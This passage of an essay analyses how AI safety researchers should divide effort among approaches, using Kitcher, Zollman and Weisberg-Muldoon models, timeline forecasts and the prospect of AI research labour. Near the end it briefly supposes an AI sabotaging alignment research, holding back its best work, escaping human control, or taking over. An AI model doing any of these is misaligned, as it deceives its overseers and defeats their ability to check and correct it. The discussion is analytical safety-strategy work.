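where p₁ is the chance that crystallography would work with unlimited effort and p₂ is the same chance for model-building. The community should divide whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN, which means that the field is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the chances are close. The table uses 100 chemists, k = 0.03, and chances of 60% and 30%.

| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Chance of success |
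|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 57% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 80 | 20 | 68% |
| Best division | 62 | 38 | 71% |

Kitcher accepts that scientists can believe one theory while working on another, but points out that a scientist seeking the truth alone would have little reason to pursue a theory that is probably false. The choice makes sense only when other people are already working on the more probable theory. A safety researcher can therefore sensibly work on an approach they expect to fail, but only because others are already working on more promising ones.

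Kitcher's historical examples are fairer than most because they include a failure. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it required impossibly large forces, and he turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory, which was wrong. Kitcher thinks it did chemistry no harm to have a few people give that theory every chance to succeed.

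He also considers two rival theories, one of which is true. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains 100 units if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. If the community divides, it may settle the dispute, which happens when one theory overcomes its problems and the other, after a fair trial, does not. If settling the dispute is worth 60 units and a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems, dividing is worth 30. Concentrating is worth less than that, 10 units, when the likelier theory has a 55% chance of being true, but more, 40 units, when it has a 70% chance. Safety researchers have a similar dispute about whether current methods will carry over to much stronger systems, and the more evenly the evidence is split, the more they would gain from funding both sides.

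### What credit for being first does

In the middle row of the table, the chemists care only about fame. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize. As more chemists choose crystallography, each one's chance of winning with it shrinks, until some do better by switching. As a group, selfish chemists are then more likely to find the structure than high-minded ones who all choose the better method.

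In science, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this priority rule as a way of allocating people among research programmes. The rule works especially well when a second success adds little to the first, as is usual in science.

For long shots, though, the incentive is weak. If a leading approach has a 30% chance of being sound, a long shot has 2%, and k is still 0.03, then by Kitcher's formula the field should send its first person to the long shot once it has about 90 people. A researcher seeking the prize instead compares their own chance of winning on each approach. With 100 people on the leading approach, each has a 0.29% chance, while a lone researcher on the long shot has 0.06%. No prize-seeker would move to the long shot until the field had about 508 people.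 This is because a newcomer to a popular approach takes most of their chance of credit from colleagues who would have succeeded anyway, and that loss to colleagues doesn't reduce the newcomer's expected prize.

Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how the priority rule might fail to draw researchers away from fashionable ideas that too many people are already working on. Kitcher's prize also requires an answer that everyone can recognise as correct. Alignment has no such answer yet, so safety researchers compete for the approval of their colleagues, who are more likely to be working on the popular approaches.

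### How fast results should spread

Even a community that divides its researchers well among approaches can settle on one too early. For much of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for stomach ulcers, acid and bacteria. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and convinced nearly everyone that no bacteria lived in the stomach, but his stain did not show the relevant species well. A Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, could not publish his results and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

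The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of this kind of mistake. Scientists choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time, and they start with different beliefs about those rates. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Nobody tests a method they think is worse, so if an unlucky run makes the better method look worse to everyone, nobody collects more evidence about it.

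Zollman compared scientists arranged in a ring, where each sees the results of two neighbours, with a group in which everyone sees all the results. After 10,000 rounds, the ring was more likely to have settled on the better method, because an unlucky result spread slowly and some scientists kept testing the method it had discredited. When the scientists started with very firm beliefs, the fully connected group did best, because it no longer gave up on a method too soon and had enough evidence to change minds eventually. In a ring, scientists with such firm beliefs often failed to agree.

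The finding that slow communication can make scientists more accurate is a weak argument for keeping results private. Wu and O'Connor (2022) review the models and their critics in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Slow communication helps mainly when the methods are hard to tell apart, which is also when scientists most need each other's data, so the extra accuracy takes a great deal of time. Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one, teams of six who saw all of each other's inventions failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. In another, poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

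Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders give most of their money to the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for the others. Researchers could then share results freely without ending work on the theories those results seem to discredit. This would suit AI safety, where a well-known objection can probably reach most of the field within days. It would not help with research that companies keep private, because outsiders cannot build on that research or tell which approaches already have enough people.

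### Searching a simulated landscape

Kitcher's chemists know their two options and the chances of each. In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), scientists have to discover their options. A grid of 101 by 101 squares represents a research topic. Each square represents an approach, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat part and can see only nearby squares.

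In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, scientists search a landscape of squares with two peaks. Controls ignore everybody else and try to walk uphill. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that someone has already explored, while mavericks prefer unexplored ones. Ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in 80 steps on average. Ten controls took about 6,000 steps and sometimes missed a peak, and ten followers never found both. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a mixture of the two is ideal in many fields.

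Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the original code in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. The controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The followers' code used "greater than or equal to" where the published rule required "greater than", so on flat ground most of them stepped back and forth between the same two squares forever. The table compares groups of ten.

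| Rule for moving | Found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, original code | 95% | 6,075 |
| Followers, original code | 0% | – |
| Mavericks, original code | 99% | 80 |
| Walk in a straight line, ignoring the hills | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wander at random, then climb any hill | 98.9% | 249 |

After the followers' code was corrected, adding mavericks no longer helped the followers explore. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The combined group still explored more, but only because of the mavericks' own exploration.

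Alexander and colleagues also separate two ideas that "division of labour" combines. The first is that people should work on different approaches, and the second is that they should choose their approaches in different ways, some by following and some by exploring. Kitcher's argument supports only the first idea, and the coding errors don't affect that argument. The second idea is less secure. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the 2009 results to implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model in which explorers and followers do help each other under some conditions. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds that diversity helps only when the problem is hard enough. On more rugged landscapes, Alexander and colleagues find that learning from others helps only in particular circumstances, and they doubt that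 scientists could know when those circumstances hold.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) still cites the original result as part of the evidence that varied groups make the best intellectual progress. Its other examples include COVID-19 vaccines, gene editing and the structure of DNA, where several teams tried different routes. But these are all successes, and failed searches may have been just as varied.

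These simulated scientists all learn a square's height when they reach it, so even a maverick knows when to turn back. Safety researchers rarely get such clear feedback.

### What the comparison with investing gets wrong

People in AI safety often defend wide search by comparing the field to an investment portfolio. One advocate argued that a field that puts everything into the option with the highest expected value fails completely if that option fails, and that investors have long known this. A 2026 essay on how to spend fast-growing safety funds likewise calls for uncorrelated bets, which it describes as a direct application of portfolio theory.

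A commenter who works on interpretability replied that the analogy is mistaken. Investors diversify to make their returns less variable, and they will accept a lower average return in exchange. Safety researchers want to reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as possible, and have no reason to accept a smaller reduction just because it is more predictable.

Suppose each person working on the leading approach adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success, however many already work on it, and each person on a rival approach adds 0.2. If all 100 people in the field work on the leading approach, the chance of success is 30%. Moving ten of them to the rival lowers it to 29%. An investor might accept a lower average return to reduce variance, but spreading people out has no such benefit here. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the variance of the outcome depends only on its probability.

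The essay proposes judging a plan by whether it survives the widest range of plausible futures, even if its median return is lower. If surviving more futures raises the chance of success averaged over all of them, expected value already favors the plan. If it lowers that average, choosing the plan for its robustness makes people more likely to die.

The commenter still thought a varied field was probably right. One good reason for variety is diminishing returns, which explain Kitcher's result. Another is personal fit: the commenter was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried, and people with different talents will spread across a field if each does what they do best. A few people working on an untested approach can also show whether it deserves more people, and can convince others to take it seriously. Independence between approaches matters because it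 raises the total chance of success, not because it makes the return steadier.

These reasons favour a narrower spread of approaches than the investing analogy does. They don't justify working on an approach just because the field lacks it, if the researcher would be bad at it and nobody would learn anything from the work.

### When an approach needs a team

The same commenter suspected that the returns from adding researchers to an approach increase at first, because doing research alone is very hard. Safety is a small field compared with machine learning, so many approaches may not yet have reached the size at which each new researcher adds less than the last.

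Kitcher has a second curve for this case. The chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once a critical mass has gathered, and levels off when the method has M people:

chance with n people = p × (3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³), up to n = M

The table applies it to the 100 chemists, again with chances of 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building.

| People needed for a method's full chance (M) | Best division | Chance of success |
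|---|---|---|
| 40 | at least 40 on each | 90% |
| 60 | 54 on crystallography, 46 on model-building | 84% |
| 100 | everyone on crystallography | 60% |

When a method needs the whole field, dividing researchers between methods is a mistake, and an even split would lower the chance of success from 60% to 45%. The commenter made a similar point about AI. If alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature, and maturity is very hard to reach, everyone in the field should work on the kind of AI most likely to become AGI. This reasoning is sound, but following it is risky because it depends on a forecast. Turner expected AI to develop through robots and game-playing agents, and a field that had worked only on those would have prepared for the wrong systems.

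Increasing returns can also keep a whole field on one approach when it ought to divide. Suppose a method needs 40 people and all 100 chemists are on crystallography, each with a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who left alone to build models would have a 0.06% chance, so nobody leaves. But if a laboratory of 20 moved together, each member's chance would rise to 0.75%. Kitcher concludes that science benefits when some laboratory directors can move their whole group to another approach.

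The field may need 40 people on a neglected approach even when each researcher is right not to be the first. A funder who wants to test such an approach fairly should therefore pay for a whole team at once, and a researcher who believes in it might achieve more by recruiting colleagues than by starting alone.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares has argued that researchers who each have their own vision of how to solve alignment do not "stack", meaning that adding more of them does not bring a solution sooner. In a toy model he called crude, every such vision would succeed after 30 years of work, so alignment would be solved 30 years after the first researcher started, no matter how many others pursued visions of their own.

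Another participant in the discussion thought it more realistic that most directions lead nowhere, and that nobody knows which until someone has looked. In that case, adding researchers helps a lot, because each can try a new direction. If 50 people each follow a different direction, and each direction has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

The toy model also depends on every path taking the same amount of time. Suppose instead that all of them work but take from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. On average, a single path takes 30 years and the fastest of nine takes 14.

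The remaining part of Soares's claim is that a second person may do little to speed up one researcher's vision if the work depends on an intuition they don't share. This counts against joining someone else's long shot, but not against starting one's own. The disagreement is then about how many people can start their own. One view in the discussion was that people with a promising intuition are rare, and that each new one tends to take a completely new direction because there is so much to explore. The participant who thought researchers stack said that most people they talked to did have research intuitions, but believed they had to fit somebody else's idea of safety research to get paid. The participant thought this belief was correct, except for people with unusual connections or a gift for explaining themselves.

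The field may have fewer independent research directions than people capable of pursuing them. Turning an intuition into a plan that a funder can understand takes time and skill, so a small grant for this planning might add more directions than a larger grant for work already under way.

### Where the people and the money are

The field's current allocation is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what belongs in each category. A 2026 post, *PSA*, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It lists only the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a research bet by Paul Christiano; probably a new organisation called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered academics and independent researchers. Most of the rest of the field evaluates what models can do, assesses risks, works on policy, studies misalignment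 or tries to control systems that may be misaligned.

A commenter estimated that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including those who study how training generalises, look inside models, or develop ways to supervise systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. The commenter agreed that much more money and effort had gone into gradual improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability. One reason is that many researchers now aim to align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then help align the next ones. The commenter thought there was a real chance that these gradual methods would fail if AI progress became very fast, but that it would be a huge mistake to call them irrelevant.

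The gap between "almost nobody" and "a few hundred" therefore depends mostly on whether gradual work counts. On the logarithmic curve described earlier, ten times as much past effort makes the next person's work worth a tenth as much. A newcomer should therefore consider alignment fairly crowded if they think work on today's models will carry over, and nearly empty if they think it won't. The post takes no position on whether the allocation is wrong, and its writers do not work on alignment themselves.

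A newcomer most needs to know how many people already work on a particular approach, and neither number shows that. A few hundred people spread evenly over 50 approaches would leave only a handful on each, but if half of them work on the same approach, the next person to join it adds far less than they would with an even spread.

Money for ambitious work is less scarce than one would expect from the head counts. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quickly recalled about $40 million in grants from a single year for technical research that uses mathematics to seek stronger safety guarantees. This was more than the funder had spent on its two flagship calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $40 million would fund 160 researchers for a year, though the funder had not yet paid out all of it. The grantmaker thought this was too little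 and wanted to fund more.

Judging proposals may now be harder than paying for them. One person with grantmaking experience said that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals, and that they usually had strong opinions and favourite directions. In interpretability, however, another researcher said that funders consulted leading experts on far fewer proposals than those experts could handle. The 2026 essay on safety funding argues that when money is plentiful, missing good projects that don't fit the usual forms of evaluation becomes a greater danger than funding bad ones. It recommends giving small budgets to many independent grantmakers. This would help if the grantmakers' judgements differed, but they will make the same choices if they all consult the same few dozen experts.

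### What careers reward

Large studies of science suggest that researchers have good personal reasons to avoid risky research. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed millions of biomedical abstracts to see whether scientists studied new chemicals and new links between them or returned to known ones. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to have a large impact, but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of having nothing to publish.

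Recognition for novel work can also come too late to help a career. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied research articles from 2001 and called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the 1% most cited, but they were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years and appeared in less prestigious journals. A hiring committee that looks at a candidate's last three years of work would tend to undervalue such papers.

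Neither study covers AI safety, but some people in the field describe similar pressures. One researcher wrote that the median safety researcher should be much more ambitious, and that jobs and funding both discourage this. The researcher guessed that someone doing unusual independent work could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious work at an AI company. A commenter agreed about jobs, because companies push people toward the problems that matter to the company now, but mostly disagreed about funding. The commenter thought the online safety community was already too enthusiastic about new ambitious ideas, and that interpretability had probably harmed the field by absorbing people who could have done something better.

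Others doubted that ambition should be encouraged. One pointed out that the median safety researcher is probably new to AI safety, and perhaps to research, and did not think such people should be much more ambitious. Another said that people who try to be ambitious often do worse research because they ignore interesting results they can't yet connect to a large goal.

If the field needs a few people to work on approaches that will probably fail, those people bear a burden for everyone else. Nicholas Wu's model of funded research showed why they would switch approaches too rarely. Wu and O'Connor also raise a question of fairness, since scientists working on less promising theories are less likely to get credit for a discovery, and they suggest compensating those scientists. In AI safety, that could mean longer contracts or a guaranteed year's salary after an approach fails, which would cost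 far less than matching what the companies pay.

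## How deadlines and AI research labour change the answer

A long contract is useful only if there is time to complete it, because an approach can reduce the risk only if it is ready before anyone builds AI powerful enough to cause the harm. Researchers call their beliefs about when that will happen their timelines. To include timelines in the estimate, researchers can multiply the chance that an approach works if finished by the chance that they finish it in time.

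### A 3-year approach and a 15-year approach

Suppose one approach takes 3 years to mature and then has a 4% chance of working. Another takes 15 years and has a 10% chance. Without a deadline, the second is clearly better.

Two forecasts in the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) can supply the missing factor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. He gave about a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had bad aims. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance of it arriving within 3 years and a 10% chance of it taking more than 100. The 15-year figures below are rough interpolations between these points.

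| | Chance if finished | In time (Kokotajlo) | Overall | In time (Ord) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year approach | 4% | 70% | 2.8% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 15-year approach | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 45% | 4.5% |

The quick approach is the better choice on Kokotajlo's timeline, and the slow one is better on Ord's. For the two to be equally worthwhile, the slow approach has to be 3.5 times as likely to work as the quick one on Kokotajlo's timeline, and twice as likely on Ord's.

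The chance that AI comes very late matters a great deal here. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, four years after the essay. Someone with the same median who thought AI had the same chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't already, would give the slow approach a 7% chance of finishing in time. The slow approach would then have to be eight times as likely to work as the quick one.

The table compares the approaches as if they took the same amount of work. If the slow approach takes 15 years of one person's career, that person could instead try five quick approaches in a row. To match them, the slow approach would need about a 20% chance of working with no deadline, 29% on Ord's timeline and 37% on Kokotajlo's. So most of the slow approach's disadvantage comes from the amount of work it takes, and the deadline adds to it.

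Short timelines favour tractable work for other reasons too. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter argued that people can plan better for a near future that resembles the present, and that early AI would be more dangerous. The commenter added that work meant for short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work meant for long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. Ord agrees that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. But he thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that if the option that looks best before considering timelines takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best about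 half the time after accounting for them.

### If nothing can help soon

A researcher might believe that catastrophe is likely within a few years and still choose a 15-year project. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short online essay, argues that if no approach can reduce the risk in the near term, near-term work is worth nothing, however urgent the problem is. A long project still has some value, because AI might take longer than expected. The essay concludes that recruiting researchers, building up the field and doing foundational work have value even for very pessimistic people. Its author does not share this pessimism and wants a variety of projects.

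The logic is sound, but the premise has to be almost exactly true. Suppose a long project has a 2% chance of working and, on Kokotajlo's timeline, a 20% chance of finishing in time, so its overall chance is 0.4%. A 3-year approach beats it if its chance of working is above about 0.6%. Suppose someone would give the quick approach a 10% chance if near-term work can help at all. To prefer the long project, they must be about 94% sure that near-term work cannot help.

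A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could justify such confidence, because people had hardly tried near-term approaches, let alone shown that they fail. Soares has given reasons to expect most of them to fail, but those reasons depend on a sharp left turn that nobody has observed. The premise also has to cover more than technical research, because a policy that slowed AI development would be a near-term way to help and would give the long projects more time.

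### Too concrete, too abstract or too early

With unlimited time, almost any starting point might lead to a solution. One alignment researcher, writing online, imagines someone who studies a single language model in complete detail, then a second, then other kinds of AI, and eventually understands them all. Someone else could start from the nature of reality and eventually reach the same understanding. A deadline makes both routes risky, because when it arrives the first person may have learned only about a model that nobody uses any more, and the second may have a theory that does not yet apply to any real system.

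The researcher recommends the narrowest project that would still solve the problem, but which project that is depends on what one believes about AI. A theory of how minds represent the world looks too abstract to someone who thinks today's language models only need to get bigger, but concrete enough to someone who expects a new kind of system. A commenter added that a solution for a type of AI nobody builds does not help.

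Specific work can also come too early. Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one way to make AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Turner's work on impact measures ran into the problem of nearsightedness.

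Ord lists changing a field's direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people as work that is better done early, because the benefits last or grow. With less confidence, he adds research that has to go through many stages in order, which needs the serial time that Soares worries about. A brief test of a low-probability idea also belongs on this list if its result would redirect other people's work.

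In 2014 the median expert forecast for human-level AI was 2040, so Ord advised leaving most specialist research for later decades. His current timeline gives a 10% chance that only three years remain. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, is now a much weaker reason to put off specific research, though it still counts against approaches that would matter only in the 2040s.

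### Searching under a deadline

A researcher with a doubtful idea and limited time has to decide whether to develop it or look for a better one. Carnehl and Schneider (2021) analyse this choice in *On Risk and Time Pressure*. Their main example is an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before the money runs out, but the mathematics also applies to research. In the model, the first idea may be fundamentally flawed. Searching eventually produces a better idea, but developing it into a solution takes more time, so a better idea found on the last day is useless.

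Carnehl and Schneider prove that the best plan takes one of three forms: work on the first idea throughout; search for another idea, then turn to the first; or start with the first, search for a while, and return to it. In every case the person ends by working on the first idea, because too little time remains to develop another. They call this last phase a Hail Mary, after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. In Wu's model, which has no deadline, the researcher never gives up looking for new approaches as long as a hard problem is still solvable.

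Suppose a researcher has ten years and an idea with a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, making it work takes 3⅓ years on average. Finding a better idea takes 5 years on average, and developing it takes another 5. The plan most likely to succeed is to search for a better idea for up to about 7 years and 8 months, then spend the remaining time on the first idea if the search has failed. This plan succeeds 61% of the time. If the researcher spends the first three years on the original idea instead, the overall chance of success is at most 52%. If the researcher never searches, it is 29%.

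People start with the first idea anyway because early success would save them a lot of effort. Carnehl and Schneider use this to explain false starts, in which founders launch a product before finding out what customers want. Greater confidence in the first idea can lower the chance of success because it delays the search. A tighter deadline can make people more likely to search early. A safety researcher who needs publications soon has a similar reason to develop the idea they already have.

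The example favours searching because it assumes the better idea is certain to work given enough time. It also assumes a known deadline, while the date of dangerous AI is unknown. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not yet arrived, the expected time left stays the same and the researcher never has a reason to begin the last phase. On a broad timeline, the expected wait can grow as years pass without AI. If Ord reached 2038 without transformative AI and kept the rest of his forecast, he would give a one in five chance that it was still nearly 90 years away.

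### What cheap AI researchers change

AI systems now do some research themselves, so trying an approach takes less of a researcher's time. Without AI, a project that takes four years and would be worth 100 years of work if it succeeded needs a 4% chance of success to break even. If AI does nine tenths of the work at negligible cost, the researcher spends about five months and the break-even chance falls to 0.4%. Cheaper AI labour cannot lower it further unless the remaining human work also shrinks.

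More labour also brings diminishing returns on the obvious options. In the lopsided field described earlier, the first 179 researchers should all work on the leading approach, so a field of 100 people would ignore the long shots. If AI makes each person as productive as ten, the field has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and the best division puts about 220 on the leading approach and 41 on each long shot, even though the long shots seem no more likely to succeed than before.

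Both calculations assume that people can recognise success. Suppose AI researchers try 1,000 approaches, of which 10 are sound, and every sound approach passes the available test. If 5% of the unsound ones also pass, there are about 60 apparent successes, and only one in six is real. If only 0.1% pass by mistake, about nine in ten are real. When checking is poor, cheap AI labour mostly produces more failures that look like successes, so it widens the search most where checking is reliable, as it is for a formal proof or an experiment with a clear measurement.

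### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

The evidence so far fits this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. In METR's original data, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that abilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR estimates human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could make the task lengths wrong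 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same METR study included work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, a common kind of safety research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In mathematics, by contrast, others can check a proof line by line, and Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI recently helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

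Ordinary research work lies somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by job, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark. That is a fair criticism of the absolute success rates, but the estimated rate on the longer tasks still more than doubled in seven months.

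METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports that METR concluded the company was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts predate METR's finding. Faster progress brings the deadline closer as well as adding labour, so anyone who accepts the finding should probably shorten both timelines.

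### Whether many AI researchers make a wide search

Ten thousand AI researchers may explore far fewer different ideas, because many of their ideas could be duplicates. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 ideas from language models, or about 200, were not duplicates.

To avoid such problems, Asaria and colleagues built a population of about 10,000 AI researchers, organised like a scientific community. A few hundred lead researchers belong to laboratories and compete for computing time. Some have instructions to take risks, some to extend what already works and some to attack other laboratories' results. Three AI judges score each proposal for method, value and boldness. One person sets the budget and announces topics, but does not assign projects.

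The first topic was how to improve the initial training of language models, so this was not safety research. The laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received funding. The laboratories soon converged on one idea, building a large model out of a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. An early paper had left open whether the computation used to train the small model cancelled the gain. Another laboratory then proposed to redo the experiment with that computation included, and ran each version three times. It reported the same quality for about 30% less computation. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree.

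The system was good at finding the weak point in a result and paying for a test of it, which human fields often do badly. It gives less support to the idea that AI labour will automatically cover low-probability research. The whole population of agents converged on one technique, and the boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh. They also haven't yet compared this system with unorganised agents using the same amount of computation. A funder who wants AI researchers to search widely may have to reserve computing time for unpopular ideas, much as Wu and O'Connor recommend for human researchers.

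### Which alignment research AI can take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate tries to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary science is harder, because people argue about what an experiment means, but they can run another one. Conceptual research, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that do not exist yet, is the hardest, because people can only think and argue, and they often never agree.

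He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and companies have strong reasons to solve the same problem in other fields. His goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would first need to know only how to build this AI and use its help, not how to align a superintelligence. He suspects that building it will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he expects such advances to matter later.

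An AI might produce conceptual work that looks excellent but is wrong, and nobody would notice. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously and proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to improve the checking of conceptual work. AIs could run large numbers of experiments on debate, on breaking questions into parts, and on how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. He admits these methods might not extend far enough. METR's result with philosophical arguments suggests the gap he feared still existed in late 2026.

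The plan could also fail if an AI sabotages its research or holds back its best work, since it might then corrupt the experiments meant to catch it. There are also few examples of excellent alignment research to learn from, and a company with a capable AI researcher might still not spend enough time or computing power on the work.

People disagree widely about how much experimental work could achieve. In one online debate, a researcher guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done well and with powerful AI to experiment on, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Anyone who agrees should expect AI labour to do most of what is needed. An opponent thought a reduction that large was impossible because many of the methods would fail together, and wanted people to work out how to build a safe system properly instead. If the opponent is right, AI labour would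 multiply effort on approaches that share a weakness.

### Whether to start a long shot now or leave it to AI

If AI will soon do a year's research in a few weeks, a person who spends years on a long shot today may save almost no time. But the AI may need a person to find the direction first.

Suppose that three years from now AI can do research ten times as fast as people, and that three of the 15 years are conceptual work that has to come first. The chances of finishing in time again come from Kokotajlo's timeline.

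| | Start now | Start in three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI can speed up only the other 12 years | ready in 4.2 years, 49% in time | ready in 7.2 years, 36% in time |
| AI can speed up everything | ready in 4.2 years, 49% in time | ready in 4.5 years, 48% in time |

In both rows, AI labour raises the approach's chance of finishing in time far above the 20% it had without help. But starting now matters much more if people have to do the conceptual part themselves. If AI can do everything, three years of human work bring the result forward by less than four months, and the researcher could probably do more good by working on something that is useful sooner.

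The approaches most worth starting now are therefore those that begin with difficult conceptual work and then need a lot of work that can be checked. The researcher's job is to develop the idea until others can test it, which means specifying a precise question, a first experiment and a result that would show the idea was wrong. A long shot that consists mostly of running many experiments can be left for AI labour later. An approach that stays conceptual to the end gains little from AI labour unless checking improves, so it still needs nearly all of its 15 years.

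Leaving work to AI also assumes that useful AI researchers arrive well before dangerous AI. Carlsmith expects that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, so this help will probably be available for some period, though it is unclear how long. If the period lasts a few months, the directions people have already prepared will matter most, because there will be little time to find new ones.

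### What slowing AI development would change

Delaying dangerous AI raises every approach's chance of finishing in time, but not equally. On Kokotajlo's timeline, a one-year delay would raise the chance of an approach that needs 5 years from about 45% to 50%, but would add only about one percentage point for an approach that needs 15 years. A ten-year delay would raise the 15-year approach's chance from 20% to about 45%. Short delays therefore mainly help work that is nearly finished, and slow research benefits much only from a long one.

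Companies' actual delays have been very short by this standard. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even in the years when Kokotajlo thinks AI is most likely to arrive, three days add less than a quarter of a percentage point to an approach's chance of finishing in time. Anthropic may still use the six weeks well, but the delay gives other researchers no reason to change what they work on.

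A pause that also holds back AIs that could do useful research loses some of its benefit, because the slow approach needs their labour. A delay does more good if it comes after AI can help with safety research and before AI becomes dangerous. Amodei has proposed legislation under which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If safety researchers could use the model during that time, and it made them ten times as productive, they could do about two and a half years of work at their earlier pace in 90 days. That would be enough to finish most of a 3-year approach, if people could check the results as fast as the AI produced them.
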